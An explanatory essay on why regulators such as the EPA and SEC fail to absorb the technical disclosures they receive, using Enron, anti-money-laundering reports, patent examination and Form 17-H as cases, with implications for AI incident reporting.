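# Information overload and absorptive capacity in regulators that receive technical disclosures

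## What happens to a filing after a regulator receives it

Disclosure laws require companies to tell a government agency, the public, or both what they know about their own products and finances. In the United States, listed companies file financial statements and risk disclosures with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Makers of drugs and medical devices send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adverse event reports, which describe harm or possible harm to a patient using the product. Chemical companies notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) when they learn that a substance may be dangerous. More recently, lawmakers have begun to ask for similar disclosures from AI developers.

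These laws assume that someone in government can read the filings and act on them. Two ideas from the study of organisations help explain why that may not happen. Information overload occurs when an organisation receives more information than it can process, so that adding more doesn't improve its decisions or makes them worse. Absorptive capacity is an organisation's ability to recognise the value of outside information, understand it and use it, which depends on what the organisation already knows.

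### One notice, five steps

Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, a US law on industrial chemicals, requires companies, as EPA summarises it, to report any information indicating that their chemical may pose a substantial risk to health or the environment. This covers, for example, a manufacturer's laboratory finding that one of its solvents damages the livers of rats. For the notice to be useful, the agency has to receive it, store it in searchable form, triage it, have experts read it and act on it.

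EPA receives these notices through an electronic portal, but someone at the company must first decide that the rat results are reportable, and the company may never file. The agency cannot tell an unfiled notice from a year with nothing to report. Companies do not always comply with reporting rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote for the state's governor, cites evidence of low reporting rates even where reporting is mandatory, as with reactions to vaccines. Sometimes the law itself leaves the event out. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act excludes near misses because it defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has already happened. A power to demand documents does not solve this problem, because regulators must know what to request and from whom, as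 *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) observes in its discussion of AI systems that companies use only in-house.

After a notice arrives, the people who need it have to be able to find it. EPA publishes non-confidential notices in a database called ChemView. It stopped publishing them in 2019 for lack of resources and did not resume until January 2022. When it resumed, EPA (2022) said the notices had always been available inside the agency, but acknowledged that outsiders had worried about whether its own risk assessors could access them. Even when a document is on an agency's server, a scientist who does not know to ask for it may not find it.

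The regulator then triages incoming reports, deciding which ones staff will examine first, or at all. EPA's toxics office gives every section 8(e) notice a screening-level evaluation to identify priorities and refer notices to other programmes. This policy sets no deadline for screening, and EPA has described working through more than 3,000 notices that still needed review and routing, and sending more than 900 of them to other parts of the agency. The SEC has no policy of screening every filing. According to its *Filing Review Process* (2019), the law requires staff to give each reporting company some level of review at least once every three years. Beyond that, staff choose what to review using criteria the agency does not disclose, so a particular annual report can go unread without anyone breaking a rule.

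The depth of expert reading also varies widely. An SEC review may cover the whole filing, only the financial statements and related discussion, or just one or two specific items. If something puzzles the staff, they can write to the company for more information. Many reviews end with no comments, and an outsider can't easily tell whether the filing was in order or the reader missed a problem. A filing that was read but not understood is therefore hard to detect, because the agency's own records show a completed review.

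In the last step, the regulator may act on the filing. EPA lists several uses for a section 8(e) notice, including risk assessments, public advisories and decisions about further testing, but receiving a notice does not necessarily trigger immediate regulatory action. This is often appropriate, since many rat studies require no further action. Showing that an agency understood a filing and wrongly failed to act requires evidence that its staff saw the danger and had the power to respond.

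| Step | Failure | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Never filed | A lawsuit, leak or accident exposes facts that the agency has no record of |
| Storage in searchable form | Filed but lost | The agency holds the document, but the staff who needed it could not find it |
| Triage | Unread | Logs show a backlog, or no reviewer ever opened the file |
| Expert reading | Read but not understood | A reviewer closed the file, and the warning was in it |
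| Action | Understood but not acted on | Internal memos describe the danger and nothing follows |

When an agency misses something, identifying which step failed makes it possible to compare the SEC, the FDA and the chemical regulators, which otherwise have little in common. It also helps avoid the wrong fix, since a better database does nothing about notices that companies never send. Early failures hide later ones, however. If an agency does not read its filings, there is no way to tell whether it would have understood them, and clearing the backlog may expose the next problem.

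### Attention and who pays for it

The idea of information overload owes much to a 1971 essay by Herbert Simon. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reproduces its main passages. Simon argued that information consumes the attention of the people who receive it, so an abundance of information creates a scarcity of attention. On this view, overload depends on how much information arrives relative to the attention available, and the same number of filings may overwhelm one office but not another.

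Simon added that most of the cost of information falls on the recipient. A company pays to write its filing, but a statute that adds ten pages to every filing also adds reading time at the agency, whether or not the agency's budget grows. *The California Report* cites an estimate that administering and reviewing mandatory reports of cyber incidents will cost the US cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years, though it expects the benefits to be far larger. Companies have little reason to save the agency reading time. Wendy Wagner, a law professor, uses the term "filter failure" for rules that do not make them select and condense information before filing it (Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*). Fear of penalties can also lead to over-reporting, in which companies file low-value reports just to be safe.

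Simon also argued that an office set up to handle information overload lightens the load on the rest of the organisation only if it absorbs more information than it produces. A triage team that forwards nearly everything with a cover note fails this test.

### What a reader has to know already

Reading a filing closely is of limited use to someone who cannot follow it. The standard account of this problem is Cohen and Levinthal's *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), which is about companies and innovation. They defined absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it "and apply it to commercial ends", and argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. They drew partly on psychology, citing an experiment in which students who had already learned the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than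 students for whom LISP was the first.

An organisation's capacity depends both on its members' individual capacities and on whether information gets from the people who understand it to the people who can use it. Cohen and Levinthal describe "gatekeepers", who watch the outside world and translate technical material for their colleagues. Even a brilliant gatekeeper is not enough if those colleagues lack the background to follow the translation. Hiring technical staff helps only slowly, because they take considerable time to integrate and much of what they need to know about the organisation is unwritten.

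The most worrying part of the theory for a regulator is what Cohen and Levinthal call lockout. An organisation needs some absorptive capacity to judge how much more it should have, so one that stops investing in a fast-moving field loses the ability to notice that the field has become important. It then sees no reason to invest, while catching up grows more expensive.

Moving the idea from firms to agencies changes several things. Firms acquire much of their absorptive capacity as a by-product of their own research and manufacturing. A regulator does not normally make the product it regulates, so it has to build the knowledge on purpose, through hiring, training or testing of its own. It does so on civil-service pay scales, often in competition with the very companies whose filings it needs specialists to read. When one of those specialists leaves, the unwritten knowledge goes too, and the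 slow business of integration starts again. (This is what the theory would lead one to expect. It is not a measurement of turnover at any agency.)

The law also limits what a regulator can ignore. The SEC has to review every reporting company on a three-year cycle, whereas a firm can ignore a technology that doesn't interest it. A company that misreads a technical advance eventually sees the effect in its sales, but an agency has no profit signal and may not learn for years, if ever, that it misread a hazard notice.

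Some scholars think government can create a substitute for that signal. Butler and Ferlie (2019), in *Developing Absorptive Capacity Theory for Public Service Organizations*, relay the argument that British performance regimes mimic market pressure by severely penalising poor results. They also relay the observation that British public bodies have often responded badly to published evidence of their own poor performance. Research on this subject is thin. Harvey, Skelcher and colleagues (2010), in *Absorptive Capacity in a Non-Market Environment*, concluded that the concept has value for public organisations and offered propositions for others to test. Butler and Ferlie's own evidence comes from an English police force and a local education partnership that adopted a project-management tool, a setting quite different from a regulator reading toxicology.

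One distinction in that literature does apply well to regulators. Shaker Zahra and Gerard George, two management scholars whose model Butler and Ferlie adapt, separate potential absorptive capacity, which is acquiring and assimilating knowledge, from realised capacity, which is transforming and exploiting it. If an agency's scientists fully understand a notice but its rules don't change, the agency may have plenty of potential capacity but little realised capacity.

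### Too much to read, or too hard to understand

Overload and weak absorptive capacity can both leave a warning unheeded in an agency's files, but they call for different remedies. Doubling the reviewing staff with people of the same background shrinks a backlog caused by volume, but does not help if reviewers lack the expertise to understand the filings. Narrower reporting criteria also save reading time without adding expertise. A few good specialists will read some filings very well but leave the rest unreviewed.

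Writers on AI policy raise the problems of volume and expertise, usually separately. Sidhu and colleagues note that a wider duty to report incidents may burden the receiving authority, particularly if people must review reports by hand. *The California Report* recommends starting with a tightly defined set of harms, because over-inclusive criteria in other fields have risked "drowning signal in noise". *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) warns that regulators may lack the technical knowledge to investigate an AI incident rigorously.

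Information overload and absorptive capacity are not fully independent. Triage is the usual response to a high volume of filings, and it requires expertise because Cohen and Levinthal's definition of absorptive capacity begins with the ability to recognise the value of information. A junior clerk can sort filings by date or company, but spotting the one odd liver result among three thousand notices takes a scientist, who then has less time to read the filings that matter.

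Volume and lack of expertise do not explain every failure. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists technical competence among the things a government body needs to receive safety information from AI developers, along with information security, independence, and "governance capacity", meaning the resources and legal authority to respond. A regulator with ample time and excellent scientists could still do nothing because it lacks the power or the will to act.

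### What the disclosure is for

How much an unread filing matters depends on the purpose of the disclosure. If it is meant to inform the regulator, all five steps have to work. If it is meant to inform the public, the agency mostly has to publish filings in a searchable form for outsiders to read. *The California Report* leans towards informing the public about AI, on the grounds that citizens, journalists, academics and civil society are often the first to identify harms from technology, especially when government resources are limited.

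Disclosure can also make a firm examine itself, because somebody has to run the test, count the injuries or sign the statement before the form can be filed. Kolt and colleagues suggest that a duty to report safety evaluations could deter AI developers from speeding up at the expense of safety. In principle this works even if nobody reads the filing, as long as the firm believes that someone might. But *The California Report* observes that companies already produce much of the relevant information for their own use, in which case the filing prompts no further self-examination. Kolt and colleagues also concede that having to disclose test results may discourage some developers from testing rigorously.

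The documents that AI developers now produce serve a mixture of these purposes. Frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, as defined by the relevant law) publish safety frameworks and system cards. Safety frameworks are policies for assessing and limiting severe risks, while system cards report a particular model's tests, risks and safeguards. Under California's law, frontier developers also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the large ones send it summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models (Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*). The incident reports and summaries are confidential, so journalists and academics cannot catch what officials miss in them.

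## Why more disclosure can leave a regulator knowing less

Asking companies for more reports can do harm even though an agency can always leave the extra ones unread. Staff have to find the important reports before they can read them, and every unimportant report makes the search harder. The example below uses invented numbers to show how much harder.

### Ten serious reports in a growing pile

Suppose an agency receives 1,000 reports a year, 10 of them serious, and its staff have time to read 200. If they choose at random, they will find 2 of the 10 on average. If they first use a quick screen, such as a checklist or software, that flags 80% of serious reports and 10% of the others, it will flag 8 serious reports and 99 ordinary ones. Staff can read all 107, so they will find 8 of the 10.

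Then companies become nervous about penalties and send 5,000 reports, but still only 10 are serious. Staff who read at random now find an average of 0.4 serious reports a year, and in about two years out of three they find none. The screen still flags the same 8 serious reports, but it also flags 499 ordinary ones. Staff can read only 200 of those 507, so they will find about 3 of the serious ones.

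| Reports received | Serious ones | Random reading finds | Screen flags | Reading flagged reports finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 2 | 107 | 8 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 0.4 | 507 | about 3 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 2 | 535 | about 15 |

The last row shows that the effect of extra reports depends on their quality. If they are as good as the old ones, the agency misses more serious cases than before, but it also finds more. It finds fewer when the extra reports are mostly worthless. To get back to finding 8 in the middle row without hiring anyone, the agency would need a screen that flags fewer than 4% of ordinary reports. Researchers have also simulated this trade-off for reports about AI. So it matters a good deal why companies send worthless material.

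### Extra pages cost the sender nothing

Wagner studied informal rulemaking, the procedure in which a US agency publishes a draft rule, takes comments from anyone, and issues a final rule that it may have to defend in court. The law doesn't limit the length of a comment, and commenters don't pay for the agency's time reading it, but the agency has to "consider" everything it receives. Appeal courts, by contrast, limit the pages, margins and font size of the briefs that lawyers send them.

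Lawyers also have a positive reason to send too much. Learner (2011), an environmental lawyer replying to Wagner in *Comments on Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, points out that a party may be unable to raise a plausible legal argument on appeal if it left that argument out of its comments. It is therefore safer for lawyers to include everything.

Wagner argues that this can end in "information capture", in which one side comes to dominate a rulemaking because dealing with all the information is too expensive for everyone else. As technical comments pile up, groups with little money, often those representing the general public, can no longer afford to keep reading and drop out. The agency then loses the people who would have told it which of the industry's claims were weak. It is left with a one-sided record and faces threats of lawsuits mostly from industry,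 so some of its decisions shift in industry's favor.

Information capture can happen without corruption. Older theories of regulatory capture rely on campaign contributions or the promise of a job, whereas Wagner thinks information capture works even on officials who are determined to resist it. Companies need not intend it either, since each may just be protecting itself by disclosing everything.

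It is unclear how often this happens. Wagner reports that a search of major newspapers over a twenty-year period found mentions of only about 15% of 90 EPA standards for toxic air emissions. That suggests few outsiders were watching, but it doesn't show that industry got the standards it wanted. She acknowledges that another legal scholar, Steven Croley, considered the theory and found limited to nonexistent support for it. Croley expects rival groups to rebut biased information, but Wagner thinks they lack the resources to do so.

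Wagner's argument about rulemaking only partly applies to routine filings. An agency usually has no duty to answer each annual report or hazard notice, so its staff can ignore long ones and a company cannot use them to wear the staff down. There is also no draft rule to fight over. A company that pads a filing gains at most a lower chance that someone notices a problem. The filter failure still applies, since nothing makes a company put the bad news on the first page. Where filings are confidential, outside groups are absent from the start, and the agency has only one side's information. Wagner fears that rulemakings will end up in this position as excess information drives those groups away.

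### Fines for staying silent

Companies sometimes over-report because the law punishes them for reporting too little. US banks must file a suspicious activity report when they suspect that a customer is laundering money. The government deliberately left "suspicious" vague so that criminals could not learn the rules and work around them. It can fine a bank for failing to report a transaction that turns out to be criminal, but does not fine one for reporting an innocent customer.

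*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) presents an economic model of what a bank does in this position. To illustrate with invented numbers again, suppose 100 of 1,000 transactions are money laundering. The bank checks each transaction for warning signs and judges correctly 90% of the time, so it suspects 90 of the criminal transactions and 90 of the innocent ones. If it reports only those 180, half of its reports point to a real crime, and 10 of the 820 transactions it does not suspect are criminal.

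Whether the bank keeps quiet about the 820 depends on what silence costs. Say that filing a report costs $100, and that the government has a 2% chance of uncovering a crime that no bank has reported. The bank's expected loss from not reporting one of these transactions is the fine, multiplied by the chance that the transaction is criminal, multiplied by the chance that the government finds out. So the bank stays silent as long as

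fine × (10 ÷ 820) × 0.02 < $100

which holds for any fine below $410,000. Above that level it is cheaper to report everything, and 180 reports become 1,000. Each report now has a one in ten chance of pointing to a crime, which is what the government would have guessed without any reports.

In the model, the government does best by investigating in proportion to the chance of guilt. With these numbers, it solves 82% of the reported cases and catches about 74 of the 100 crimes when the bank reports selectively. When the bank reports everything, the government has to spread its effort evenly and catches about 16.

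Fines can also be too low. If checking a transaction costs the bank $50, it prefers not to check when the fine is below roughly $38,000. As fines rise from zero, prosecutions therefore increase and then fall back to their starting level. Takáts finds that very high fines are worse than none, because the bank still pays for checks and paperwork that give the government no information.

Takáts argues that fines should fall as money laundering becomes more harmful, since the government will investigate harder and failing to report will already be riskier for the bank. Cheaper reporting makes things worse because it lowers the fine that triggers blanket reporting. If software cuts the cost of a report from $100 to $10, that fine drops from $410,000 to $41,000. Takáts therefore suggests charging banks a fee for each report.

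The model depends heavily on the assumption that a short report cannot convey how strongly the bank suspects a transaction. If banks could attach an honest score to each report, the government could sort the reports itself, and the large number of reports would do less harm. But honest scores are hard to get when banks fear fines for scoring too low. A drug company deciding which side effects in a trial to report may face a similar choice.

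Takáts cites national trends as evidence. Fines and restitution rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. The annual number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount laundered hardly changed. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the agency that receives the reports, complained in 2005 that banks increasingly seemed to file them "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

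This evidence fits the model, but it also fits other explanations. Prosecutors' priorities may have changed after the attacks of September 2001, and the trends include no comparison group of banks that faced lower fines. The agency's complaint is more direct evidence of defensive filing, but it does not establish that useful reports were overlooked as a result.

Italian evidence points partly the other way. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, used detailed data on the number and quality of banks' reports to compare changes across banks before and after inspections. Inspections led banks to report more, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This finding is compatible with Takáts's model, which also predicts that moderate pressure helps, but it means that a rise in reports after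 a crackdown isn't proof of crying wolf. Concern about crying wolf is still why both the US and Europe moved from fixed reporting rules towards a risk-based approach, according to dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022) in *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?*

### True but hard to read

A company can also hide a problem within a single report with obscure language. Learner complains that the nuclear industry writes "spontaneous combustion" when it means a fire. It is hard to prove from real filings that anyone chose such language to mislead, because the subject may be complicated or the engineer may write badly.

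*Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2022) describes a laboratory experiment in which one participant, the sender, had to report private information truthfully to another, the receiver. The sender could choose how complex to make the report. The task did not require complexity, so any complexity in a report was the sender's choice. Senders chose complex reports more than half the time and benefited from doing so, because receivers made mistakes in reading them.

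Disclosure law mostly prohibits false statements and omissions, which makes it a poor check on the senders in the experiment, who committed neither. In principle, receivers could have protected themselves by treating a needlessly complex report as bad news, since a sender with good news would want to be understood. If all receivers had done so, senders would have gained nothing by making their reports complex.

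A regulator's staff may be better at interpreting complex disclosures than people in a laboratory. They read many filings from the same industry, and they can write back and demand a plain answer, as SEC reviewers do. But real filings are far harder than a laboratory task, and questioning a company takes time that staff could spend on another file. The experiment shows that incentives can produce needless complexity, but it is still unknown how much of the complexity in actual filings arises this way.

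### Less time for each file

An agency that has to review every file has less time for each as the number of files grows. Patent examination provides an unusually good measure of the effect of having less time. The US Patent Office gives examiners a set number of hours per application and cuts that allowance by 10 to 15% with each promotion to a higher pay grade. An examiner of artificial intelligence patents gets 45.1 hours at grade GS-7 and 23.4 at GS-14. An examiner who cannot find and explain a reason to reject an application in that time is supposed to grant it.

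*Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) followed individual examiners through these promotions, using data on more than a million applications and about 9,000 examiners between 2002 and 2012. As an examiner rose from GS-7 to GS-14, the time per application roughly halved and the share granted went up by 10 to 19 percentage points.

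Lack of time seems to have been the cause. Examiners cut back most on rejections for obviousness, which are slow because they often require piecing together several earlier documents. The additional patents also seem to have been worse. Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where patent offices spend more on each application and use similar standards. Both foreign offices approved the American patents granted at GS-14 less often than those granted at GS-7, by 7 percentage points.

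Besides changing how much time examiners have, promotion to the top two steps gives them the right to sign off some or all of their own decisions. Carelessness resulting from that right is unlikely to explain the higher grant rates, because rates also rose at earlier promotions that brought no such right, and they tended to fall again as examiners spent years at the same grade. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that giving every examiner as much time as a GS-7 would lead to 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year.

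The comparison follows the same examiners through their careers, so it separates the effect of time from that of expertise unusually well. Their decisions became more lenient even as they gained experience. The direction of the error depends on what the office does by default. A rushed patent examiner grants the application, because the law requires a grant when the examiner finds no objection. An agency that receives hazard notices usually does nothing by default, so its rushed readers would probably miss dangers more often than they raise false alarms.

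### What an unread report is still worth

Defenders of broad reporting have a good answer to part of this problem. A bank report that nobody opened when it arrived may be valuable years later, when a detective searches for a suspect's name. The agency with 5,000 reports struggled because it did not know which 10 it was looking for, but the other 4,990 hardly slow a detective who has a name to search for. Judge and Kashyap (2024) credit the US anti-money-laundering regime as a whole with a "pivotal role" in facilitating law enforcement, although that does not show how often unread reports prove useful.

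The detective needs a lead from somewhere else, and often that lead exists only because the harm has already happened. This is tolerable when the aim is to convict a money launderer, but much less so when the report was a warning about a chemical, meant to keep people from getting hurt.

Searchable archives also make large volumes of filings cheaper to handle. Learner recalls that in the 1980s and 1990s, consumer and environmental groups in disputes over electricity prices had to demand utilities' financial filings through legal requests, and the utilities could drain the groups' budgets with objections. By 2011 the groups could get SEC filings from EDGAR, the commission's online database, with a few keystrokes. This weakens Wagner's argument somewhat, since poorer groups can now stay in a dispute longer, though they still have to pay someone who can understand the filings.

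## Unreviewed company and broker filings at the Securities and Exchange Commission

SEC staff did not review Enron's last three annual reports, which were publicly available online through EDGAR. Enron, an energy and trading company, filed for bankruptcy on December 2, 2001, after years of accounting that hid its debts and losses. It was then the largest company ever to go bankrupt in the United States. Congressional staff examined how the SEC had handled the company's filings and published their findings in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Financial Oversight of Enron* (2002).

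### How Enron's reports went unreviewed

The SEC's Division of Corporation Finance had about 330 employees, 107 of them accountants, to review the filings of more than 17,000 companies. A company that wants to sell new shares must file a registration statement and cannot sell them until SEC staff declare the statement effective. An annual report describes the past year and requires no action from the SEC. Staff therefore screened every registration statement, reviewed every initial public offering, and reviewed annual reports in whatever time was left.

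A stock market boom used up that time, as the number of initial public offerings the SEC examined rose from 805 in 1995 to 1,350 in 2000. In fiscal year 2001, the division completed a full or financial-statement review of only 2,280 of 14,600 annual reports, about 16%. Its goal was to review each company's report at least once every three years, but 53% of companies had gone longer than that without a review. Many reports did not get the quick screening that staff used to decide whether a review was worthwhile, and the SEC did not track how many were screened.

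SEC staff reviewed Enron's reports for 1995, 1996 and 1997, each time only because Enron or an affiliate had a merger or share offering before the agency. The review of the 1996 report took three days and produced no comments. The review of the 1997 report produced 15 comments, none of them close to the fraud that later emerged. Staff closed that review in February 1999 and counted three years from that date, so the next was due in 2002. They did not review the reports for 1998, 1999 or 2000.

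SEC staff told the Senate committee that, apart from the schedule, Enron's report for 2000 would not have met their other criteria for review. Yet some of the warning signs could be spotted with little knowledge of accounting. Enron was among the fastest-growing companies in the country, its main business had changed from energy to trading, and it listed more than 50 pages of affiliates. At least one large institutional investor had kept Enron out of its actively managed portfolio as early as 1998, partly because its filings were so complicated.

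The change of business also left Enron's filings with the wrong group of reviewers. The division assigns companies to review groups by industry, and until February 2001 Enron was in the group for natural resources and food companies. The SEC moved it to the financial services group only after Enron asked for a transfer. In August 2001, after the press questioned Enron's accounting, the division marked the company's next annual report for review, but Enron collapsed before filing it.

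### What a full reading would have found

Enron's 2000 report contained much that the SEC could have questioned. Footnote 16 described dealings with an unnamed "related party", and everyone the committee staff consulted, including people at the SEC, agreed that such dealings generally deserve a closer look. In one of them, Enron sold unused fibre-optic capacity for $100 million and recorded a profit of $67 million. The buyer was a partnership controlled by Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, but readers had to open a second filing to find his name. Enron also mentioned contracts that it might have to settle early if its share price or credit rating fell, but did not disclose that about $4 billion was at stake.

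Enron filed the report in April 2001, when it was probably already too late. The committee's staff thought a review could have done little more than hasten the collapse, and a rough calculation supports them. *How Busyness Influences SEC Compliance Activities* (Gunny and Hermis, 2019) reports that in 2005–2013 the SEC sent its first letter to a company about its annual report an average of 152 days after filing. At that pace, Enron would have received questions around the start of September 2001. If it had then taken about four months to answer, as it did with the SEC's letter about its 1997 report, it would have answered after the bankruptcy.

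The 1999 report was a better opportunity. Enron filed it in March 2000 with an earlier version of footnote 16, which named Fastow's partnerships and disclosed that "a senior officer of Enron" was involved. The SEC could have questioned Enron about that report 15 months before the company failed.

Even so, the answers might not have revealed much. SEC reviewers check whether a filing is complete, comprehensible and consistent with other available information, a process one of them called a "desk audit". They rely on the company's auditor to check the figures against its books, and Enron's auditor had helped to structure many of the deals that made its accounts look better. The SEC reviewed Enron's 1997 report but did not detect that the figures were already inaccurate and probably fraudulent. An accounting expert whom the committee staff consulted after the collapse found the report "murky",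 with no sign of fraud on its face.

Wall Street analysts did no better with the same public documents. All 15 who covered Enron at major firms were recommending its shares when the scandal broke, although their employers also wanted Enron's investment banking business, which gave the analysts a reason not to examine the company too closely.

A careful review of the 1999 report would probably have led the SEC to ask awkward questions about Fastow's partnerships, and might have stopped some of the later deals. Much of the rest could not be detected from the filing alone. The SEC also had trouble following up on what it did understand. In 1991, an Enron subsidiary asked to record all the expected profit from a gas contract on the day it was signed. SEC accountants questioned the company over months of letters and two meetings before agreeing in 1992. They had no procedure for checking afterwards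 how Enron used the permission, and the company appears to have abused it.

### The three-year rule and comment letters

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made the SEC's goal of a review every three years a legal duty. The act lists factors the SEC should consider when deciding which companies to review, such as a large market value, a volatile share price or a recent correction of past accounts.

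The three-year minimum would not have helped with Enron. Staff had finished a review in February 1999, so the rule would have let them wait until February 2002, two months after the company went bankrupt. An earlier review would have required someone to identify Enron as a risk. The minimum is more useful for the thousands of companies that no one has singled out, because it prevents the SEC from ignoring them indefinitely.

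When reviewers find that a company has broken an accounting rule or explained something poorly, they send it a comment letter. They may ask for more information, a correction to the filing or a change in future filings. The company is supposed to respond within 10 business days, but it can ask for an extension within that time. Several rounds of letters may follow before the reviewers write that they have no further comments. The SEC publishes the letters on EDGAR at least 20 days after that.

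### What heavy workloads do to reviews

Researchers can read the comment letters, but when there is no letter, they cannot tell whether the SEC reviewed the report. Gunny and Hermis therefore jointly estimated the probability that the SEC reviews a company, based on features such as its size and recent accounting corrections, and the probability that a review leads to a letter.

They used the time of year to measure workload. About 71% of the companies in their sample ended their financial year in December, so those companies' reports reached the SEC at around the same time. The sample contained 26,620 annual reports from 2005 to 2013, and the SEC sent comment letters on 7,386 of them (28%).

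In the raw data, December companies received more letters than others, but they also tended to be larger, and large companies get more attention. After adjusting for such differences, Gunny and Hermis estimated that a reviewed report was 1.56% less likely to draw a letter in the busy season. The letters staff sent then were 1.92% more likely to make the company correct its accounts and 3.74% more likely to question how it recorded revenue, a common area for manipulation. These small differences suggest that busy reviewers dropped minor points first. The letters also took longer to arrive, though the delay was shorter for large companies.

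The study tested whether staff missed serious problems by looking at 16,249 reports that the SEC had very probably reviewed. Companies that filed in the busy season were no more likely than others to correct their accounts later for reasons unrelated to a comment letter. This is only partly reassuring, because the test can't count errors that nobody found. Companies also choose when their financial year ends, and those that choose December may differ in ways the adjustments did not capture.

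A busy season that comes every year is easy to plan for, and a former employee told the researchers that the division hired temporary staff for it. SEC reviewers also have no fixed deadline for their letters, so they can spend longer on a file. Patent examiners with too few hours, by contrast, granted more weak patents.

Sudden increases in work are harder to absorb. The SEC staff who review annual reports also review share offerings and acquisitions, which arrive in unpredictable waves. Ege, Glenn and Robinson (2020), in *Unexpected SEC Resource Constraints and Comment Letter Quality*, found that the SEC's letters about periodic reports, such as annual reports, were of lower quality when these waves unexpectedly stretched its staff. They also link the weaker letters to a wider gap between what insiders and investors know, and to share prices that respond less to earnings news. These market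 effects are less certain than the drop in letter quality, because waves of deals often come at unusual times for share prices anyway.

The two studies are compatible if reviewers cope better with a peak in workload that they can predict. Enron's reports had gone unreviewed during a boom in share offerings, which is harder to predict.

### Reviews in 2025 and 2026

The SEC now has fewer companies to review than in Enron's time. The SEC Office of Inspector General (2025), the agency's internal watchdog, put the number that must file regular reports at more than 7,400. Its auditors called for better records of how staff choose companies and decide how deeply to review them. It is hard to learn from a bad choice without a record of why the reviewer made it. The auditors also told the division to finalise its guidance on the Sarbanes-Oxley review requirement, 23 years after Congress passed the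 act (*SEC’s OIG Report*, 2025).

The number of comment letter exchanges about companies' regular reports has generally fallen over the past decade. It peaked in 2015, reached a low in 2021, recovered briefly and fell again in 2024, according to data in Dunshee (2025). The decline could reflect better filings or lighter reviews.

A government shutdown in the autumn of 2025 then stopped work on filings. According to staff remarks at a conference, described in *Corp Fin's Disclosure Review Program* (2026), more than 1,000 registration statements had piled up when the SEC reopened on November 13, and companies filing one for the first time were waiting about 70 days for initial comments. This backlog resembles the surges that Ege and colleagues studied. If their finding holds, the SEC's letters about annual reports may have been worse too, but someone would have to compare the letters to find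 out.

In May 2026, the SEC Office of Inspector General (2026) suggested that staff could save time by narrowing the reviews required every three years according to risk. This would give reviewers more time for the riskiest companies, but it would also make the SEC rely more on the screening that did not select Enron for review.

### Confidential reports from brokers

Enron's filings were public, and journalists eventually questioned its accounting, but the reports that large brokers file under section 17(h) of the Securities Exchange Act are confidential.

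Congress created the Form 17-H requirement after Drexel Burnham Lambert collapsed in 1990. In about three weeks, Drexel's parent company had borrowed roughly $220 million from its brokerage business without the SEC's knowledge. The parent could not pay its debts, and the broker went bankrupt too. Congress wanted the SEC to see such dangers earlier. Since 1992, brokers that belong to a larger group and have at least $20 million in capital have had to file the form quarterly and annually, with details of the group's structure, finances, risk policies and legal disputes.

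After the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008, a senator asked the SEC's inspector general to examine how the agency used these reports. The inspector general's audit, *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), found that 146 brokers were due to file and that one full-time specialist and one part-time accountant ran the programme. They examined six brokers' filings in detail. They rarely, if ever, looked at the other 140 brokers' filings, and usually did so only when a particular question came up.

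Brokers did not file 47 of the 146 reports due for the last quarter of 2007. Staff generally did not chase the missing reports, because they would probably not have read them anyway. In late July 2008, even one of the six important brokers still had not filed a report that was due in March.

The reports that did arrive were hard to use. Only 20 of the 146 brokers filed electronically, and the auditors saw a large backlog of paper. The auditors checked filings from ten brokers and found that staff took an average of 48 days to process a report. Brokers had 105 days after the end of the year to submit their annual figures, so the information could easily be five months old before anyone could look it up.

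Even a careful reader would have learned too little from the filings, because the 1992 rules did not require audited accounts and required only peripheral information about derivatives. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on some other asset, and they can carry large hidden risks. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Broker-Dealer Risk Assessment Programs* (2002) recommended updating the rules and found that the programme had lacked a supervisor since October 2000. Six years later, the rules were unchanged and still officially temporary.

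The SEC's Trading and Markets division, which was in charge, objected that the auditors had overlooked a good reason for concentrating on six brokers. Brokers covered by the programme, or exempt because they had closer supervision, held $605 billion of cash that customers could withdraw at any time. Groups under closer supervision by the SEC or the Federal Reserve held $531 billion of this, and the six brokers held another $60 billion. The 140 brokers whose reports went unread held only $14 billion, or 2.3%.

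This is a reasonable defence of reading six reports first, but it does not explain why staff fell behind on those six. It is a weaker defence of the programme as a whole, which was also meant to warn of trouble in financial markets, because a broker that holds little customer cash can still endanger other firms. If the other 140 reports were not worth reading, the SEC could have stopped asking for them. The division agreed that the $20 million threshold was too low but had not changed it. The Office of Inspector General pointed out that collecting the reports gave the impression that the SEC was monitoring all 146 brokers.

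The confidential risk summaries that California collects from large AI developers are more like Form 17-H filings than like Enron's annual reports. If officials don't read the summaries, the public may not find out until an auditor checks.

### Bear Stearns, whose reports the SEC did read

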